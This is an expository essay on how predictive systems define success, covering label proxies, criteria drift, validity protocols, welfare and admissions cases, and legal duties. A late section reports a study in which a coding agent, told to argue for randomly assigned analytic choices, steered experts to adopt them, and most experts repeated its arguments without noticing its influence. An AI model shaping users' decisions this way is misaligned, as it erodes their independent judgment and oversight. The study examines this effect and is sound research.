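In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and three of the researchers behind the New York bail study, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, argue that building a system can reveal a criterion. A manager who rejects an applicant can give almost any reason, and may not know the real one. A developer has to choose a target variable, features and training data, and investigators with access to these can change an input and see whether the output changes. Collier's test at St George's would have been impossible with a human assessor, who would have remembered the first version of the file.

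This benefit requires records and access to them. Chicago Booth reports that the four expect companies to resist keeping and disclosing the data, because storage is expensive and disclosure could reveal trade secrets, so they think the law may have to require both. Access may not be enough, since staff at St George's could see what the program weighed and the school kept using it. Wang and colleagues agree that formal rules make discrimination easier to see, but they add that a model applies one settled idea of fairness to everyone, whereas human decision-makers have to keep discussing what is fair.

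This argument against examining the criterion first has some merit, because a developer may not foresee which people a target variable will rank lower. But the college can inspect a ranking of old files without rejecting anybody. A developer can also specify a target precisely without ever debating whether it is fair, as CarCorp's staff did.

### Criteria that change as people see outputs

People often discover what they want by looking at what a system produces. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners who used a tool for checking language models' answers. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading led them to revise the criteria, some of which depended on the particular answers they had seen. Models have improved greatly since then, but their users still have to work out what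 they want. They can't simply delegate the grading to a language model either, because Reiter and colleagues found in 2026 that the labels these models give change with how the questions are laid out.

It is unrealistic to require a complete success criterion before anyone sees an output. Suppose the college decides that merit means high first-year grades, and the model's first ranking favours applicants who are likely to take easy courses. The tutors object, and realize that they care about how hard a course is. They could not have listed every such consideration in advance.

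But not every revision is an improvement. The data scientist replaced heart disease with kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict, while the tutors in the example revised their criterion because they had learned something about merit. If the college writes down its first version and the reason for each change, other people can tell these cases apart. Criteria drift is therefore a reason to treat the stated criterion as a draft and try it on a small sample before paying for a full set of labels. The college should then test the revised criterion on fresh files, in case the tutors have only fitted it to the first few they saw.

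### Knowledge that nobody can state

Experienced people may respond to things they can't put into words, and a long record of their decisions may preserve some of that knowledge. A criterion that a committee writes quickly could lose it. Researchers have made this argument about both ethics and journals' publication records. Kim and colleagues describe a system that learned from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases, following the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought the convictions of thoughtful people are to ethics what observations are to science.

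The evidence that decision makers have useful unspoken knowledge is not encouraging. Goldberg's psychologists, Dawes's committee and New York's judges mostly did worse than models of their own decisions. But these studies all measured decisions against one recorded outcome, so they would have missed any knowledge that served another goal. Even if such knowledge exists, a model can learn it only if the features contain what the decision maker was responding to, and a tutor may have noticed something at an interview that nobody wrote down.

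Still, a long practice can be useful evidence even if nobody fully understands it. If tutors admitted a certain kind of applicant for decades and the college's new definition of merit ranks those applicants last, the college should find out why the tutors admitted them before it dismisses the practice as prejudice. It can compare the definition with the tutors' decisions only if it has stated the definition. Because an old criterion may reflect unspoken knowledge, people should be cautious about replacing it, but that is a poor reason not to examine it.

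### The examiners' own values

The people who examine a criterion have values too, so examining it may only replace one group's preferences with another's. For example, counting chronic illnesses gave fairer results than counting spending, but a simple count gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one.

Kim and colleagues try to avoid this problem by deriving principles from logic. One of their principles is that a person's reasons for an action must be consistent with everyone acting on the same reasons. Someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everybody with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and he could no longer get away with it. Applying the test requires facts about shops but no moral intuition about theft. Even readers who accept the test cannot use it to decide how many needless recalls are worth one detected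 cancer.

Voting isn't neutral either. Kim and colleagues cite Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, whose members voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

The objection that no criterion is neutral doesn't justify keeping the old one, which isn't neutral either. A college that doesn't examine its criterion keeps its former tutors' values, whether or not anyone still agrees with them. The objection does weaken the demand for justification, if that means a proof that every reasonable person would accept, but the college can still offer reasons that applicants and staff can dispute. If no criterion is neutral, it also matters who does the examining. Wang and colleagues worry that predictive systems move authority from public representatives to technical experts, and a panel of ethicists or auditors could do the same.

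### Before training or only before use

The case for acting before training depends mostly on what it would cost to change the criterion later. Suppose a company plans to spend $50,000 on raters' comparisons, and a review of the raters' instructions would cost $5,000. If the review finds a fault that would otherwise force the company to collect all the comparisons again, it saves $50,000. On cost alone, the review is worthwhile if

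chance of finding such a fault > cost of the review / cost of starting again,

which is 10% in this case. The deadline is then even earlier than training, because the company has to hold the review before the raters begin.

If a hospital already has records of both spending and illness and can train a new model for $200, a $5,000 review before training would cost more than the retraining it might avoid. The hospital should still hold the review before it uses the scores to choose patients, but it would be better to train a model on each measure first and show the reviewers which patients each model would select. The care-management software did harm only once hospitals used its scores, so a review after training but before use could have prevented the harm.

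People may grow attached to a system they have built, as Franglen perhaps did at St George's, so cost is not the only consideration. An organisation that plans to examine the criterion only once the model is finished should at least decide beforehand who, other than the builders, will have the authority to reject the model.

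## How the examination is done, and what it has found

A team examines a success criterion by writing down where its labels came from and what they leave out, then showing the answers to people who can reject the project. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) sketch a protocol for doing this with models that inform official decisions. They dislike checklists of steps to complete before release, because these assume the model will be released. They want teams to discuss whether a model is appropriate in the setting at all.

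The protocol by Coston and colleagues has five parts. The team describes the decision, then considers whether the label is a good measure of the construct, whether each feature is plausibly connected to that construct, and whether the model will work for people outside the training data. Finally, the team weighs these answers against other considerations, such as efficiency. Coston and colleagues illustrate the parts with imagined answers from a child welfare office. They call the protocol a skeleton, and say that people who would use it must help write the detailed questions.

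### A question for an oracle

One of their prompts is to imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future. The child welfare office might ask it whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. By asking this, the office names the construct before anyone looks at which columns the database contains.

The team then lists the outcomes it does have and notes how each could differ from the oracle's answer, and for whom. The office has records of repeat calls to its hotline and removals from home, both imperfect proxies for harm. For example, poor families and families of colour attract more repeat calls than other families at the same level of risk. Because of decision dependency, the office should also ask the oracle what would happen if staff didn't investigate.

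At the invented college, one tutor might ask the oracle which applicants would graduate if admitted, and another might ask which would gain most from a place. The college has to choose between these questions before it can judge whether any label is good.

### Who produced the label, and why

Guerdan and colleagues drew a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, to help researchers trace how a label came about. It separates five things that a dataset tends to run together:

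| Part of the diagram | At the college |
|---|---|
| The construct | Ability to complete a demanding degree |
| The recorded proxy | First-year average |
| Features the model can use | School marks and the application form |
| Information only people had | A tutor's impression at interview |
| The decision | Admission |

The college can then go through everything that affects the proxy and name the people involved. A student chose the course, a lecturer marked the essays, and a tutor let the student in. Each had a reason, and some may have had little to do with ability. A lecturer might mark generously to keep a small course from closing.

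The diagram also has arrows from the decision to both the construct and the proxy, and the two effects can go in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a medical programme that improves patients' health but increases what the hospital spends on them. A model trained on spending would rate these patients as sicker because the programme raised their spending.

Fewer things can go wrong when the decision cannot affect what the model predicts. If an app estimates the nutrients in a photographed meal, the label may still be inaccurate, but the user's decision about whether to eat it doesn't change what the meal contains.

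Researchers often skip this step. Guerdan and colleagues found that only a small fraction of experiments on how people and AI make decisions together examined problems with the label. Studies usually score both the person and the model against whatever outcome the dataset contains.

### What the label leaves out

The college's list of omissions for graduation would start with the 600 rejected applicants and should also include students whom the definition misclassifies. If "graduated" means within four years, a student who took five because she had a job counts as a failure, along with one who dropped out in the first month. This misclassification affects poorer students more than others, so it can change the ranking as well as the overall graduation rate.

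Sometimes the success criterion leaves out a whole goal. Coston and colleagues give the example of a child welfare office that wants to reduce both immediate danger and long-term neglect but trains its model on only one of them.

People can also be missing from the data, which makes a fairness test unreliable. Coston and colleagues cite research on New York's stop-and-frisk records in which a model's error rates were equal across groups among people whom police had stopped, but clearly unequal among all residents. In lending data, the gaps between groups were notably smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants. The college would face the same problem if it tested a model on the 400 students it admitted and then used it on everyone who applied.

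### Candidate labels on the same cases

A team can check a doubtful label against a record that different people produced, as the developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool did with hospital records. Coston and colleagues report that the tool's scores, which predict removal from home, also identified children at higher risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay for an injury. The developers concluded that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm. But injuries are a weak measure of neglect, and scores that predict injuries well on average could still be too high for poor families.

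The college could train one model on first-year grades and another on graduation, using the same 400 students, and have each choose 100 of this year's applicants. Suppose 70 applicants are on both lists. The tutors then read the files of the 60 applicants who are on only one list, 30 from each. If the 30 chosen only by the grades model are mostly applying for courses with generous marking, the tutors have found a fault in the grades label.

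Somebody then has to sign off, and the college might give this job to a lecturer, a current student and a person from outside, and let the developer present the results but not vote. They would sign a page that states what the college means by merit, which label it has chosen and what the label omits. The page might define merit as the ability to complete a degree with the support the college now offers, and use graduation within six years as the label. It might also commit the college to admitting 20 borderline applicants by lottery each year, to learn how people it would normally reject turn out. If the signatories find no label good enough, they should be able to stop the college from training a model.

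### Trials with admissions and welfare records

In *Deliberating with AI*, Angie Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried a form of this examination with real admissions records. They built a web tool that let lecturers and students train models on a graduate school's past decisions. Participants used the models to see what had counted in the past, not to choose applicants. They then discussed which of those criteria they endorsed and how the school should decide in future.

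This is a good use of a model that copies decisions, because a committee can argue about a weight it can see. It also involves students, who have been subject to such decisions. As a case study of deliberation, it can't show whether the school later chose better students, or whether a different group would have endorsed the same criteria.

Amsterdam went further with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The labels came from the results of about 3,400 earlier investigations by city staff. The city excluded gender, nationality and age from the features, and chose a type of model whose scores people could explain. It also consulted outside experts and a council representing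 welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

In the city's tests, the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers changed how much the training examples counted until the gap had largely gone. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city abandoned it.

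Amsterdam examined the features and the error rates more thoroughly than most organisations do, but its tests relied on the investigators' findings and so could not reveal any bias in them. The labels also covered only people whom staff had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants, most of whom staff might never have investigated. Either problem could help explain why a correction that worked on old cases failed on new ones. The pilot doesn't show which did, but it let the city find the fault before using the model on everyone.

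### When a language model chooses the target

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write prediction code, and the model may then determine what the code predicts. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would detect decision dependency. They gave each model a short task description, a list of the variables and ten rows of data. The tasks concerned child welfare calls, a healthcare programme and job training. In all three, the user needed to know how people would fare without help, but the records included people who had received it.

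Each model answered 30 times for each dataset at each of seven levels of guidance, which produced 9,240 responses. The shares whose code estimated the right quantity were:

| Guidance | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How help affects outcomes and when staff will use the predictions | Six earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
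| The same | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The target, the assumption and the method | Six earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| The same | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models could do the task when given a few plain sentences about the setting. Without this guidance, they usually predicted whatever outcome was in the file. Results also varied between the newer models. Of the 34 correct responses on child welfare without guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 7, and the other three models wrote 3 between them.

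Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on job training because economists have written so much about that dataset. If so, 78% is too optimistic for an employment office with unfamiliar records. The 2% for healthcare is less serious than it sounds, because fewer than 1 in 100 patients in those data had enrolled in the programme, so including them would change most predictions very little. The same mistake matters much more in Allegheny County, which the child welfare data imitate, because staff there investigated about half of all calls.

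Many responses mentioned the problem without solving it. In 57% of the newer models' unguided responses on child welfare, the explanation stated that investigations affect outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Most of these responses included a warning that the code predicted outcomes under past practice, so an analyst could have caught the error by reading the explanation, but not by just running the code.

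The models also tended not to state the assumptions behind correct code. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to write code that trains only on people who had received no help, just 21% of the responses named any assumption that this method requires. They recommend that analysts themselves specify the target, the training population and the assumptions, then check which rows and columns the code uses. They haven't yet tested whether this advice improves real projects.

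The experiment covered only this one fault. For example, the healthcare task used the cost of care as its outcome, so a response could pass even if it used the same flawed label as the care-management software.

### Experts who adopt an agent's choice

One safeguard is to have an expert choose the target while an AI agent does the rest. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much of that choice the expert still makes. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the study of what causes what, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each practitioner worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour and recommended whether to expand the programme or end it.

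The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes one of them, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Suppose the advice raises yields by 10% and costs by 20%. Yield per hectare then rises by 10%, while yield per dollar falls by about 8%. Both calculations are correct, so the verdict on the programme depends on whether the cooperative cares more about land or money.

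Another choice was whether to weight results by production or count every farm equally. Suppose one large farm grows 90 tonnes and gains 10%, while nine small farms grow 10 tonnes between them and each loses 5%. The programme raises yields by 8.5% if results are weighted by production, but lowers them by an average of 3.5% if every farm counts equally. An analyst who picks one of these methods is also deciding how much a small farmer's loss matters.

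For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but the participants didn't know this. The agent argued honestly for that option and had instructions to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants who ignored the agent would have matched the coin half the time. Zhang and Coston report that the actual participants matched it 86% of the time across the four choices, and 92% of the time for the outcome measure. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they still switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

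The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at about 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. But the four earlier coin flips were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not plan this second analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%, but the result fits the farm examples, in which the choice of measure almost entirely determines the verdict.

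Participants remembered most of their choices accurately, but 77% of them justified the choices with the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. This complicates an examination that relies on asking people why they chose a label. If an analyst at the college had chosen graduation as the label because an agent suggested it, she might sincerely give the agent's reasons as her own.

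The agent in the experiment was instructed to argue for one side, so an ordinary agent, which has no such instructions, may have less influence. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and worked on a single task with invented data. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. But agents have leanings without anyone assigning them. One with no instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so many analysts using the same agent could end up with the same definition of success.

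Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. The college can get some of the same benefit if its tutors write down what they mean by merit before anyone consults an AI.

### Published criteria and legal duties

Some developers already publish part of their success criterion. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

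Outsiders can dispute a published value and compare a model's answers with it, which they can't do with preferences hidden in a reward model. But a value like "care" leaves more cases undecided than a detailed rule does. The person or model that grades answers in training has to decide those cases, much as Anthropic's raters decided for themselves in 2022 what "helpful" meant.

Governments have begun to require similar records. Coston and colleagues note that Canada has required its government agencies to assess the impact of their algorithms since 2019. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data used to train high-risk systems, which include many systems for university admissions, hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers must consider where the data came from, how people labeled them, and what gaps and biases the data contain. They must also formulate their assumptions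 about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent".

A European college that trained a model on first-year grades would therefore have to state its assumption that grades measure merit. Article 10 also requires the data to be relevant to the system's purpose, but it lets the college decide what merit is. The EU planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as admissions and hiring.

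In the United States, the best-known dispute about such a system is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley says that employers who used Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. He alleges that the screening tools reflect employers' biases and learned from biased data. In July 2024 the court let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. In these rulings the court decided whether the claims could go ahead, not whether the tools discriminate or what labels they had learned from.
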